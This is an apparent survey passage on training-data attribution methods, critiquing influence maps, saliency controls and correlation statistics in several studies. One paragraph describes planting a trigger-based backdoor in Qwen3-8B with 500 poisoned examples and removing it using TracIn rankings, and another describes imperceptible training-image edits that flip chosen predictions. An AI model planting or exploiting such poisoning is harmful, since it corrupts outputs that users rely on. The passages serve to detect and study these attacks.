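However, Kim and colleagues compared whole datasets, and averaging over them would hide a match between individual questions. If two datasets contain the same 64 questions in different formats, only 64 of the 4,096 pairs match a question with itself. A cosine of 0.5 on those pairs would add only 0.008 to the uncorrected average. The experiment shows that gradients don't share a direction for "arithmetic" across formats, but not whether a particular arithmetic problem would retrieve the same problem in another format.

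### Shared words and known causes

Influence rankings for individual queries seem to depend partly on the query's wording. Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, ranked 100,000 training documents for each of 100 prompts paired with the model's answers. They did this once with influence functions and once with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and doesn't involve the model. For the language model OLMo2-1B, the two top-100 lists had 11 per cent of their documents in common, against 0.1 per cent by chance, though the overlap ranged from almost complete for some queries to none for others. When they replaced influence functions with plain gradient dot products, the overlap fell to 1 per cent. Since BM25 lists change with the words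 of the query, the 11 per cent overlap suggests that the influence lists partly do so too.

These results don't establish that the retrieved documents taught the model its answer. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested attribution methods on correct answers whose likely cause they knew. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one small language model on a full corpus of up to 5.6 billion tokens and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For those items, an attribution method should retrieve the removed sentences.

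Sindlinger and colleagues tested grammar with pairs of sentences such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". They computed each training sentence's influence on both sentences in a pair and ranked the training sentences by the difference. Influence common to both test sentences cancels out, so the ranking reflects only influence that depends on the changed word. If a method gave every training sentence the same score for both test sentences, all the differences would be zero.

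All three methods they tried divide out the length of the gradients. One is a plain cosine, and the other two also correct for curvature. The table gives the best result of the three on the largest grammar model and the two models for facts.

| Property | Share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier, as in "There are few cars" | 86% |
| Restrictions on word order in questions; words such as "anymore" that need a negation | at most 51% |
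| Reflexives such as "himself" | 30% |
| World facts, general corpus | 35% |
| World facts, Wikipedia | 26% |

Plain cosine was consistently the weakest. BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, better than all three methods, and matched the best of them on questions. Its success on reflexives is unsurprising, because the two test sentences differ only in the word that BM25 can look up.

Many of the other retrieved sentences were still relevant. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" also helps a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Counting such sentences as errors makes the methods look worse than they are. But among the retrieved sentences that had a reflexive, fewer than 3 per cent on average used a different reflexive from the one in the test sentence, so the methods retrieved sentences based on the particular word much more than on the grammatical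 rule.

An ordinary prediction doesn't come with a matching incorrect sentence whose influence can be subtracted. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training examples by their influence on the correct sentence alone, the results for "there", questions and facts stayed fairly similar. For reflexives and words like "anymore", this ranking was not enough to retrieve the relevant sentences.

Facts were also difficult because the retrieved sentences often left out one of the two names involved, though a model would seem to need both together to learn, for example, that Paris is the capital of France. With Wikipedia as the training data, only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences under one of the curvature methods mentioned both names, while 66 per cent mentioned just one. This may partly reflect how the model learned. Removing the sentences about a fact lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 percentage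 points, so much of the evidence was probably elsewhere in the corpus.

Fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22 per cent of the top ten, overlapping with these groups. Most named one of the right places or people. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranks to the division by gradient length, which keeps outliers from filling every list but also gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

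## Demonstrations that change the test input and keep the training example

The most direct way to check whether a training map depends on the test input is to keep the same training photograph, change the test photograph and compare the two maps. Bacha and George did this with training photographs that each show two kinds of thing.

### A photograph of a person and a dog

Their photographs come from Pascal VOC 2012, which covers 20 kinds of animal, vehicle and household object and allows several labels per photograph. They took a training photograph containing a person and a dog, and computed its Grad-Cos map for two test photographs, one labelled "dog" and one labelled "person". The most influential region of the training photograph was the dog for the "dog" test photograph and the person for the "person" one. They found the same pattern with a training photograph of a cat and a person.

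An ordinary saliency map for a fixed output would be identical in both cases, so these maps do depend on the test input. However, the two test photographs differ in their labels as well as their pixels, and either difference could have moved the map. The usual loss for pictures with several labels treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. With that loss, the test gradient is

$$g(z_*)=\sum_c (p_c-y_c)\,\nabla_\theta F_c(x_*),$$

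where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if the test photograph has that label and 0 otherwise. The label affects only the weights $p_c-y_c$, while the pixels affect both the weights and the gradients of the class scores.

A much simpler method that uses only the test photograph's label might have produced the same pictures. It would draw the saliency map of the "dog" score on the training photograph when the label is "dog", and the map of the "person" score when the label is "person". Bacha and George present their maps as more specific than feature attribution alone, but they do not compare them with these class-specific saliency maps.

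Two controls would separate the effects of label and pixels.

| Test inputs compared | What differs | What a change in the map would show |
|---|---|---|
| A photograph labelled "dog" and one labelled "person" (Bacha and George) | Pixels and label | Dependence on the class, on the individual photograph, or on both |
| Two photographs labelled "dog" | Pixels | Instance-level dependence |
| One photograph scored first as "dog" and then as "person" | Label | The label alone can move the map |

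For the same-label control, one test photograph might be a close-up of a dog's face and the other a side view of a running dog. If the map shifted from the training dog's muzzle to its legs, the label could not explain the shift. SmoothGrad adds random noise, so two runs on the same pair of photographs already give slightly different maps. To be meaningful, the difference between the maps for the two test photographs would have to exceed the difference between repeated runs.

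The control with two labels also needs care. Suppose a test photograph shows a dog with its owner, and the network gives each class a probability of 0.9. If we label the photograph "dog" only, the loss treats the person as absent. The dog gradient then has a weight of −0.1 and the person gradient a weight of 0.9, so the person dominates a calculation meant to be about the dog. Keeping one term of the sum at a time avoids this problem. If the map still shifted from the dog to the person, the label would be enough to explain Bacha and George's result.

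Two training photographs are also too few to show how often the effect occurs. Bacha and George do not say how they chose the photographs, or whether each one ranked highly for both of its test inputs. If a photograph ranked highly for only one test input, a user would never see its map for the other. Pascal VOC provides a box around each labelled object, so a larger study could measure how much of the map falls on the dog across hundreds of photographs.

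### Cases with a single test photograph

In Bacha and George's example, a model misclassified a sheep as a dog, and the training map marked the dog in a training image of a dog and a sheep. The example included only one test photograph, so the map might have marked the dog for any test input.

If the training picture is labelled with both dog and sheep, learning from its sheep should help the network recognise the test sheep. The picture's harmful score therefore suggests, even without the map, that the dog had more effect than the sheep. The map is consistent with this.

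A useful second test input would be a sheep that the network classifies correctly. If the network divides its probability only between "sheep" and "dog", the prediction errors for the two sheep are parallel, so any difference between their Grad-Cos maps must come from the gradients of the class scores. If the same training picture were equally harmful to both predictions, with the same region marked, it would not explain why the network misclassified only one of the sheep.

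A similar case comes from DualXDA, the method that replaces a network's last layer with a support vector machine and draws heatmaps over the test and training images. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) presented an earlier version of the method, and the later paper on DualXDA added further examples. In one of these, the test photograph shows a dalmatian. The training photograph that counted most against the class "dalmatian" shows a collie next to a dalmatian but has the label "collie". The training heatmap marked the dalmatian, not the collie, as the part that counted against the class. One would expect this from the wrong label, because the network had learned from an animal that looks like the test dog but is called a collie.

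We could also use this photograph in a version of the person-and-dog demonstration that avoids the problem with labels. In DualXDA, the explained class affects only the strength and sign of a training map. If we replaced the test dalmatian with a collie and the map moved from one dog to the other, the change must come from the features of the test photographs. It could still be class-level dependence, since all collies might have nearly the same features. Comparing the maps for several test collies would show whether the dependence goes beyond class.

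Yolcu and colleagues also keep the test photograph fixed and change the training photograph, in an example with a wolf and foxes. Each training photograph gives its own heatmap over the test photograph. The effect is clearer in a test photograph of a bee house that includes a beekeeper's hat, because the hat counts as evidence for the class only when the training photograph shows a similar hat.

Here the map over the test photograph depends on the training photograph. In the notation used earlier for DualXDA, this map is

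$$\lambda_{ic}\sum_k f_{i,k}\,m_k(x_*),$$

which is the formula for the training map with the two images exchanged. The features of one image determine how much weight each part of the other receives, so a different test photograph can change a training map in the same way. The hat example makes this easier to picture, but does not show how large the change would be between two ordinary test photographs of the same class.

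The individual heatmaps can also give a different impression from their sum. For a test photograph of a rabbit, the maps from training photographs of rabbits marked the whole body as evidence for the class. The maps from other animals with similar fur marked the fur as evidence against it. Few of those animals had long ears, so the ears stood out when Yolcu and colleagues added up the maps from all the training photographs. Someone who looked only at the map from the top-ranked rabbit would not see that the fur was also evidence for other animals.

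### Erasing the arc or the base of a digit

Yolcu and colleagues also edited a test image and tracked the same training images before and after the edit. They started with a handwritten "2" and took the five training images with the highest positive scores for it. Three had a similar arc at the top, and their training maps assigned much of the credit to it. The other two lacked the arc, and their maps assigned the credit to the base.

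They then made two altered copies of the test digit, one without its base and one without its upper half, and recomputed the scores and maps. Erasing the base lowered all five scores but didn't change the order of the training images. Erasing the upper half lowered the scores of the three images with the arc more than those of the two without it, and those two moved up to second and third place.

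The drop in scores is weak evidence by itself. Yolcu and colleagues chose these five images because they scored highest for the intact digit, so almost any change to that digit would probably lower their scores. An edit can also weaken all the test image's features at once, and halving them would halve every score, because each score is proportional to $f_i\cdot f_*$.

The change in order is more informative, since uniform weakening can't produce it. The ratio between the new and old scores of a training image is

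$$\frac{f_i\cdot f'_*}{f_i\cdot f_*},$$

where $f'_*$ denotes the features of the edited digit. The weight $\lambda_{ic}$ cancels out. For the ratio to differ between two training images, the edit must change the proportions of the test digit's features, and the images must respond differently to that change. Images with the arc lost more when the arc disappeared, which is the pattern that their training maps predict.

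The explained class also appears to have stayed the same. With DualXDA and non-negative features, a training image can score positively only for its own labeled class. The five images scored positively for the intact "2", so their label is "2", and they could not have remained among the highest-scoring images if the explained class had changed. The test pixels therefore changed while the class stayed fixed, a control missing from the person-and-dog demonstration.

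Erasing the base of the test digit also reduced the relevance at the base of the training digits in the training maps. Some of this reduction follows from the lower scores, because LRP keeps the total of each map close to its score. If a score halves and the pattern stays the same, every part of the map becomes half as strong. Showing that the pattern changed would require comparing the base's share of the total before and after the erasure, but Yolcu and colleagues present the maps only as pictures.

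Half a digit is also an unusual test input, and the method's designers chose this single example. A more demanding version would compare two complete test digits, one with a wide arc and one with a prominent base, and repeat this for many such pairs. Erasing equally large parts of the digit at random would give a baseline for how much the order changes when the edit is unrelated to the marked region.

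### Removing the image from the test input

Yao and colleagues made a larger change to the test input in their experiments with MOSAIC, which attributes influence in vision-language models to sparse features. They computed the influence of training examples on each test example with and without its image, keeping everything else the same. They did this for the models Qwen and Gemma on three tasks: captioning photographs taken by blind people (VizWiz), answering questions about photographs (GQA) and assessing findings in chest X-rays (CheXpert).

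The correlations between the rankings of training examples with and without the image were between −0.797 and −0.564. For the sparse features, they were between 0.543 and 0.795. Yao and colleagues conclude that the image strongly affects which training examples matter, while the features that carry the influence remain more stable.

These are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Taken at face value, −0.8 would mean that the most influential training examples with the image tend to be the least influential without it. That would be strange, because there is no obvious reason why removing an image would reverse the ranking. Even if the image changed everything, we would expect a correlation near 0.

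The negative values probably come from how the comparison selected its training examples. MOSAIC preselects a list of candidates for each test input and computes full influence only for those. The lists selected with and without the image had few examples in common. The correlation covers every example on either list, so most examples have a score in only one condition. Yao and colleagues don't say what value they used for a missing score, but zero would be a natural choice.

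Suppose the candidates are A, B and C with the image, and D, E and F without it. In the first condition, A, B and C rank first to third, and D, E and F tie at zero. In the second, D, E and F rank first to third, and A, B and C tie. The correlation across all six is −0.87, although we can't tell from either list how its members would have ranked in the other condition.

The same calculation works for longer lists that partly overlap. Let $J$ be the proportion of the combined list that appears on both lists, and let $p=(1+J)/2$ and $q=(1-J)/2$. If the lists are long and of equal length, missing scores count as zero, and the ranks of the shared examples are unrelated, the correlation is about

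$$\rho\approx-\frac{3q^2}{3pq+p^3}.$$

With no overlap, this is −6/7, or −0.86. The fourth column of the table applies the formula to the overlaps that Yao and colleagues report, and the other figures are theirs.

| Task and model | Overlap of the lists ($J$) | Correlation over both lists | Predicted from overlap alone | Correlation over shared examples | Correlation of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
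| GQA, Qwen | 0.123 | −0.564 | −0.63 | 0.260 | 0.599 |
| GQA, Gemma | 0.051 | −0.755 | −0.76 | 0.183 | 0.543 |
| VizWiz, Qwen | 0.021 | −0.793 | −0.81 | 0.279 | 0.584 |
| VizWiz, Gemma | 0.052 | −0.774 | −0.75 | −0.063 | 0.571 |
| CheXpert, Qwen | 0.145 | −0.606 | −0.59 | 0.570 | 0.737 |
| CheXpert, Gemma | 0.026 | −0.797 | −0.80 | 0.850 | 0.795 |

In five of the six settings, the predicted correlation is within about 0.02 of the reported one. Low overlap is therefore enough to explain the negative values, and nothing suggests that the rankings reversed. Among the examples on both lists, the correlation is positive in five settings and close to zero in the sixth.

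The correlations also do not show whether helpful examples became harmful. MOSAIC ranks training examples by the absolute size of their influence, so an example that changed from strongly helpful to strongly harmful could keep its rank.

The experiment does show that removing the image replaced nearly all of the top training examples. On average, the top eight with and without the image shared at most 7 per cent of their examples, and for Gemma they shared none on any task. The target answer stayed the same, so the answer alone can't determine which examples MOSAIC retrieves. This matters because the retrieved examples often share the answer. When Yao and colleagues asked what a man in a photograph was wearing and the model answered "jeans", the three most influential training examples also concerned jeans.

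But removing the image removes most of the input, about 93 per cent of the tokens in VizWiz and 78 per cent in CheXpert. The VizWiz prompt is the same for every photograph, so without images the VizWiz test examples have identical inputs and differ only in their target captions. The models learned these tasks with images, so their gradients may change a great deal simply because an input without one is so unusual. Replacing the image with another photograph of a man in jeans, while keeping the question and answer, would better test whether the retrieved examples depend on the particular photograph.

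The correlations for features avoid the problem with missing candidates because the same features are available in both conditions. However, they may be high because some features are active in many inputs and could strongly influence almost any prediction. Comparing two unrelated test examples would show how much agreement to expect from such features alone, but Yao and colleagues do not report this baseline. Without it, and because low overlap explains the negative correlations for training examples, the contrast between unstable examples and stable features is much less clear than it appears from the figures.

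The feature rankings also don't show whether the marks on a given training image moved. A bottle feature could keep its overall rank while its share of one training photograph's influence rose or fell. The examples on both candidate lists would allow a direct comparison, because MOSAIC scores their patches and words in both conditions, but Yao and colleagues compare only the total influence of these shared examples.

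## Experiments that alter training pixels

One way to test a training map that marks a dog's muzzle is to erase the muzzle from the training photograph, train the network on the altered version and measure the loss on the test input. If the map is right, erasing the muzzle should change that loss more than erasing an equally large patch of grass. This is a stronger test than inspecting the map by eye, because most viewers will find the map convincing if it marks where a person would look, whether or not that region affected the prediction.

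Remove-and-retrain, from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), is a similar test for ordinary saliency maps. The test computes a map for every image in a dataset, blanks out the highest-scoring pixels, trains a new network on the damaged images and measures how far accuracy falls. Without retraining, accuracy might fall because the damaged images look strange to the network rather than because the missing pixels mattered, a problem that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes. But the maps explain the original network, not the retrained one, so the results might not hold for the original, as *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out.

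This objection is weaker for training maps because they describe how a training image affects the parameters, and only training can produce such an effect. But the usual form of remove-and-retrain has another limitation. According to *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022), it measures which features matter for a model's accuracy, not for any specific prediction. Maps that ignored the test input could therefore score well on it. An experiment on training maps has to measure the loss on the test input each map was made for.

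### Keeping only the marked pixels

Bacha and George ran such an experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained a small network for ten epochs on 90 per cent of the training images and set the other 5,000 aside. For each of 50 randomly chosen test images, they used Grad-Cos to find the 20 most helpful set-aside images, which gave 1,000 pairs. They computed a training map for each pair and smoothed it over 30 noisy copies.

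Bacha and George kept only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in the map and replaced the rest with the dataset average. They then trained the network for one step on this masked image and recorded the change in loss on the test image, where a negative change means the step lowered the loss. For comparison, they repeated the step from the same starting network, keeping a random $k$ per cent of pixels instead.

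| Pixels kept | Change in loss, random pixels | Change in loss, marked pixels | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.083 | −0.156 | −0.073 | −0.116 to −0.030 |
| 20% | +0.083 | −0.078 | −0.161 | −0.215 to −0.108 |
| 30% | +0.074 | −0.042 | −0.116 | −0.164 to −0.068 |
| 40% | +0.050 | −0.052 | −0.103 | −0.147 to −0.059 |
| 50% | −0.009 | −0.066 | −0.058 | −0.100 to −0.015 |
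| 60% | −0.031 | −0.086 | −0.055 | −0.096 to −0.013 |
| 70% | −0.079 | −0.100 | −0.021 | −0.057 to +0.016 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 | 0 |

The marked pixels did better than random ones at every level up to 60 per cent. At 70 per cent the interval includes zero, as expected, because the two masks then share most of their pixels. The maps therefore contain some information about which pixels help the test image.

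At 20 per cent, altering random pixels raised the test loss by 0.083, while altering the marked pixels lowered it by 0.078, so about half of the gap comes from the random pixels. A baseline that raised the loss less could narrow the gap considerably, even if altering the marked pixels lowered the loss by the same amount.

Oddly, keeping 10 per cent of the pixels also helped more than keeping 20 or even 70 per cent. If the map simply ranked pixels by usefulness, keeping more of them should bring the result closer to that of the full image. The label may explain this discrepancy. An image with 90 per cent of its pixels replaced is almost uniform, and training on such an image labelled "dog" mainly makes the network predict "dog" more often. The most helpful images probably usually share the test image's label, so a training step on one of them would lower the test loss whichever pixels remained.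 Training on a completely uniform image with the same label would show how large this effect is, but Bacha and George do not report that case.

The intervention doesn't quite match the map either. To first order, replacing pixel $p$ by the dataset average $m_p$ changes the influence score by

$$(m_p-x_p)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_p}.$$

A pixel that already equals the average can have a very large derivative, but replacing it with the average changes nothing. Ranking pixels by the derivative times the change in the pixel would therefore suit the experiment better than ranking by the derivative alone. The current ranking probably puts the maps at a disadvantage, so a better one might widen the gap.

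The network had never trained on the set-aside images, so the experiment shows what it could learn from them, not what it had learned from the images that influenced its existing predictions. The experiment also covers only helpful images, although Bacha and George use harmful ones to explain why their network mistook a sheep for a dog.

### Comparing the marked pixels with better baselines

Random pixels are a weak baseline because a fifth of a CIFAR-10 image is about 205 pixels, which hardly show an object when scattered. Pixels from a smoothed map tend to lie close together, so they may preserve a recognisable piece of the object. Keeping a compact block at a random position, or the centre of the image, would be a fairer comparison.

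*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the positions of missing pixels give a retrained network additional cues. If the remaining pixels trace the outline of a dog against a uniform background, the network can learn from the outline regardless of what the pixels inside it look like. Filling the gaps with a fixed value causes other problems, which *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) reviews. One remedy it describes is to measure the drop in accuracy on a separate proxy model, trained with randomly masked pixels so that it can handle masked images. Taking Bacha and George's training step on such a model would probably reduce the harm from random pixels, but their maps describe the original network.

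None of these changes would show whether the map depends on the test input. An ordinary saliency map of the training image, drawn for that image's class, would probably also beat random pixels because it would mark the dog, but its mask would be the same for every test image. Bacha and George did not include this control, so their result is compatible with maps that do not change with the test image.

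The decisive control swaps the maps. Take two test photographs of dogs, A and B, and a training image that is helpful for both. Make a map for each, keep only the pixels marked by one map at a time, and measure the change in loss on both test photographs. Results that supported test dependence might look like this:

| Pixels kept in the training image | Change in loss on A | Change in loss on B |
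|---|---|---|
| Those in the map for A | −0.10 | −0.04 |
| Those in the map for B | −0.05 | −0.09 |

Each test photograph benefits most from its own map. Writing $\Delta_A(m_B)$ for the change in loss on A with the pixels from B's map, the average advantage of the matching map is

$$\tfrac12\big[\Delta_A(m_A)+\Delta_B(m_B)-\Delta_A(m_B)-\Delta_B(m_A)\big],$$

which is −0.05 here. Both photographs have to enter the calculation, because one map may simply be better than the other for every test input. If A's map gave −0.10 and −0.09 while B's gave −0.06 and −0.05, A would still do better with its own map, but the formula would give zero.

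Both test photographs show dogs, so a clear advantage for matching maps would be evidence that the explanations depend on the individual test image and not just its class. A swap between a dog and a ship could not provide this evidence, because those images also differ in class. The control requires little extra computation, since Bacha and George would only need more of the maps and training steps they already used.

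### A thousand pairs from fifty test images

Bacha and George calculated their intervals as if the 1,000 pairs were independent. But each test image occurs in 20 pairs, and the results within those 20 are probably related. For example, a test image with a large gradient responds strongly to every training step, while one whose loss is already near zero can hardly improve.

If the gaps for pairs with the same test image have a correlation of $\rho$, and the groups are otherwise independent, the intervals should be wider by a factor of

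$$\sqrt{1+19\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the factor is about 2.2, and the interval at 20 per cent becomes roughly −0.28 to −0.04. This interval would exclude zero up to a correlation of about 0.42. The other intervals would include zero at lower correlations, starting at about 0.10 for the interval at 10 per cent and about 0.04 for those at 50 and 60 per cent. A simple remedy is to average the 20 gaps for each test image and calculate the interval from the 50 averages.

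The gap also varied widely between pairs. At 20 per cent, the width of the published interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.86, more than five times the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, the marked pixels would have done better than the random ones in only about 57 per cent of pairs. The real distribution is probably not normal, so the share could be higher or lower, but the average gap is a poor guide to how reliable the map is for a single pair.

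All the pairs also come from one trained network, so the intervals leave out variation between training runs.

### One training step and full retraining

Taking a single step from the finished network requires much less computation than training again, but it measures the effect of one more update, not the effect of the original training. To first order, the change in test loss is minus the step size times the dot product of the gradients of the masked image and the test image. The map comes from the cosine of the same two gradients, so the experiment largely checks whether pixels chosen to keep the cosine high also keep the dot product high. This check is useful because a derivative describes tiny changes and the mask replaces most of the image, but it is not independent evidence that the marked pixels mattered during training.

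The two scores can also diverge because the dot product depends on gradient length. A masked image is an unusual input for the network, so it may have a high loss and a long gradient. A long gradient magnifies the step's effect, whether the step raises or lowers the loss. Reporting the cosine after masking, alongside the change in loss, would separate the effect of gradient direction from that of length.

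In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) define influence by the behaviour to explain (such as the test loss or a class score), the intervention (such as removing an example or giving it more weight), and the training process that follows. Two methods that differ in any of these may give different rankings even if both are exact.

Li and colleagues compared rankings of training examples by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They used a logistic regression on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and a small image network on CIFAR-10.

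| What changes | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One training step against five | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| One training step against re-optimising, estimated with the inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |
| Test loss against the test input's class score | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Removing an example against giving it a large extra weight | 0.771 | 0.060 |

A value of 0.043 means that the two rankings agree on about 52 per cent of pairs, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Agreement is this low because a single step moves the parameters along the example's own gradient, with nothing to oppose it. When the network trains until it settles again, the other training examples counteract this movement in the directions they constrain. Taking five steps instead of one doesn't help, since the network is still far from settling.

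The near-zero agreement between removing an example and giving it extra weight on CIFAR-10 calls for more caution. The two methods gave matching signs for only 11 per cent of examples, far fewer than chance would produce. The network had probably not fully converged, so optimising it further changed the test loss by a similar amount whichever example the researchers altered. This shared change could outweigh the effect of individual examples. On the clothing pictures, where the model has a single optimum, agreement was 0.980 for a very small extra weight and fell as the weight grew.

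These comparisons concern whole training examples, not pixels. But the one-step and re-optimised training maps also differ by the inverse Hessian, so they may well mark different regions. Bacha and George's experiment supports the claim that their maps describe the effect of one further training step on an image. It does not show what the network would predict if the masked image had been in the training set from the start.

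In a larger experiment that did include retraining, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 of which taught it to answer wrongly when the prompt contained certain markers. The model then gave the wrong answer to 81 per cent of such prompts. They used TracIn, which adds up influence over several saved states of the model, to rank the training examples by their influence on the wrong answer's score. Removing the top 500 and fine-tuning again cut the rate to 5 per cent, the same as removing exactly the 500 faulty examples. Removing the top 500 by the gradient dot product from a single saved state left the rate at about 80 per cent. LESS, which uses gradient cosines, did no better with the same target.

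Full retraining is hard to apply to one image's pixels because the expected effect is so small. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so masking the dog's muzzle in one image leaves thousands of others that show one. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* reports a similar problem with tabular data. After retraining, removing variables with high importance scores reduced accuracy about as much as removing variables with lower scores. The scores may have been poor, or other variables may have contained the same information. A negative result from retraining on masked images would be ambiguous in the same way.

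One way to measure small effects is to train many networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes datamodels, which train many networks on random subsets of the data and then fit a linear regression. The regression uses the presence or absence of each training example to predict the output for one test input, and each coefficient estimates an example's influence. The same method could work for image regions if random parts of selected training images were masked in each run, with the regression estimating how each part affects the output for the test input. Dividing 20 images into quarters gives 80 coefficients, so this would take at least 80 training runs and, with noise, probably many more. TRAK takes less computation than datamodels because it replaces most of the retraining with a linear approximation, but the test would then depend on gradients again.

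*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) comes close to combining the two kinds of evidence. It draws pixel maps on influential training images and separately measures the effect of refitting a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's features, without any images of one animal. This shows whether that animal mattered to the probe, but not whether the marked pixels did.

### Changing training images to flip a chosen prediction

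In 2017, Koh and Liang changed pixels in training images and retrained only the top layer of a network. They computed the changes for one chosen test photograph at a time and kept them too small to see. The network learned to tell dogs from fish from 1,800 training images, and it classified 591 of 600 test photographs correctly.

Each of the 591 test photographs had its own altered training set. Changing a single training image flipped the prediction for 335 of them (57 per cent), changing two flipped 77 per cent, and changing ten flipped all but one.

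This is stronger evidence than Bacha and George's in one respect, because the predictions changed after retraining and not just after one extra step. The derivative of the influence score evidently contains information that matters for the chosen test photograph. It is unclear how specific that information is, because Koh and Liang do not report how many of the other 590 predictions changed each time. In a separate trial, they computed one change to a training image for 30 photographs of the same dog together. It flipped the predictions for 16 of them, so a single alteration can affect many related test inputs.

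The result is also little evidence about which regions of a training image matter. The changes could fall anywhere in the image and were too small to see. Measured in pixel values, they were less than 1 per cent of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class, but measured in the features that feed the top layer, they were about as large as the corresponding distance. Koh and Liang thus found directions of change to which the network was extremely sensitive, and these need not correspond to a muzzle or a fin. Their success doesn't guarantee that erasing a visible region would also work.

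The setting was also favourable because only the top layer was retrained. This makes retraining a simple problem with a single optimum, where influence estimates are most accurate. Koh and Liang expected the changes to become less effective as the number of training examples grew.

### Removing features from the model

Yao and colleagues tested MOSAIC by removing sparse features while the model answered and checking whether the answer changed. To choose the features for each test example, they added up each feature's influence across the retrieved training examples and took the features with the highest totals. On questions about photographs (GQA), removing the top 256 of 8,192 features changed 38.3 per cent of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.3 per cent for removing the 256 most active features.

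The reverse experiment kept only the top features, and it showed that those ranked highly by influence matter to the prediction. With the 64 most influential features, Gemma gave its original answer for 75.0 per cent of examples, compared with 48.3 per cent with the 64 most active.

But this test doesn't change the training data or retrain the model. If removing a "bottle" feature changes an answer, the model relied on that feature, but the change doesn't show that the model learned it from a particular training photograph or from the patches marked in that photograph. Two maps that placed the bottle feature in different corners of the training image would get the same result if the feature's total was the same in both.

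The baselines don't isolate the contribution of the training data either. Yao and colleagues compared influence with activation, how often a feature is active, and random choice. None of these takes the answer into account, but MOSAIC's ranking uses the gradient of the loss on the answer. A ranking based on that gradient and the test input's own activations, without any training examples, might have flipped just as many answers.

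To test whether the marked location matters, one could delete the bottle feature only from the marked patches of the training photographs and fine-tune the model again. One could then compare the result with that of deleting the feature from other patches where it is active. Using patches marked for a different test question would also test whether the location depends on the test input. Yao and colleagues list stronger validation against retraining as future work.

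## Tests with a planted shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Researchers can plant one, for example by pasting a red square onto every training photograph of a sheep. If the network comes to rely on the square, the researchers already know that a good explanation should mark it. Nobody knows what an explanation should mark in an ordinary photograph, since a network may recognise a sheep by its wool, its legs or the grass around it.

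These tests depend on the network having learned the shortcut. To check this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, took images that lacked the planted feature and that the model did not assign to the class associated with it. They added the feature and measured how often the prediction switched to that class. They counted a model as relying on the feature if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10 per cent of the time for every feature and class.

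### A red patch on photographs of sheep

Bacha and George fine-tuned ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the training photographs of sheep. They left the test photographs unaltered. The network learned to identify sheep by the square, so it often classified test sheep as cows.

For one of these misclassified sheep, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep in the test photograph. Grad-Cos retrieved training photographs of sheep with the red square, and the training map marked the square.

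The comparison shows why it helps to look at training images. The mistake happened because the test photograph had no square, and a heatmap over that photograph cannot mark a missing square. But the comparison doesn't show that the training map was needed. The square was on the training photographs of sheep, so any method that retrieves sheep will also retrieve squares. An ordinary saliency map of the retrieved photograph, drawn for the network's own "sheep" score, would probably mark the square too, because that score depends heavily on it.

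A later experiment in *Learn to Rank* (2026) supports this expectation. A vision transformer was fine-tuned with a small white circle on every training image of sunglasses, and its accuracy on sunglasses with the circle rose to 100 per cent. An explanation network built for the original transformer at first marked the usual features of sunglasses. The network's heatmap moved to the circle over up to five steps of adjustment to the fine-tuned transformer. The heatmap explained the output for the image it was drawn on and involved no other image.

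### Seventeen patch frequencies

Bacha and George also varied how often the shortcut appeared. They took three classes from CIFAR-10 (dogs, ships and automobiles) and put a coloured square in the lower right corner of a share of the dog images in the training set. They used 17 shares between 0 and 100 per cent and trained a small network from scratch for each.

To see whether the network had learned the shortcut, they added the same square to test photographs of ships. As the share of training photographs of dogs with the square rose, the network classified these ships as dogs more often. It still recognised dogs in test photographs without the square until nearly all the training photographs of dogs had one.

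For each of the 17 networks, they chose five patched test ships and found the ten most harmful training images for each ship, which gave 50 training maps per network. They kept the top 10 per cent of pixels in each map and measured what proportion fell inside the square. This proportion rose with the share of patched training dogs, and they conclude that the maps increasingly locate the shortcut as it becomes more common.

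The rise could also come from which training images are retrieved. When few dogs in the training set have the square, few of the retrieved dogs may have it, and a map can't mark a square that isn't in the photograph. Suppose 20 per cent of the marked pixels fall in the corner when a dog has the square, and 2 per cent when it doesn't. If one in ten retrieved images has the square, the average is 3.8 per cent. If nine in ten have it, the average is 18.2 per cent, although the maps for dogs with and without the square haven't changed. Averaging only over retrieved images with the square would remove this effect.

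The size of the square also limits the result. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the top 10 per cent is about 102 pixels. A 5-by-5-pixel square could contain at most a quarter of them, and would contain about 2.4 per cent by chance. A proportion of 15 per cent would therefore be strong evidence if the square were this size, but weak evidence if it covered an eighth of the image.

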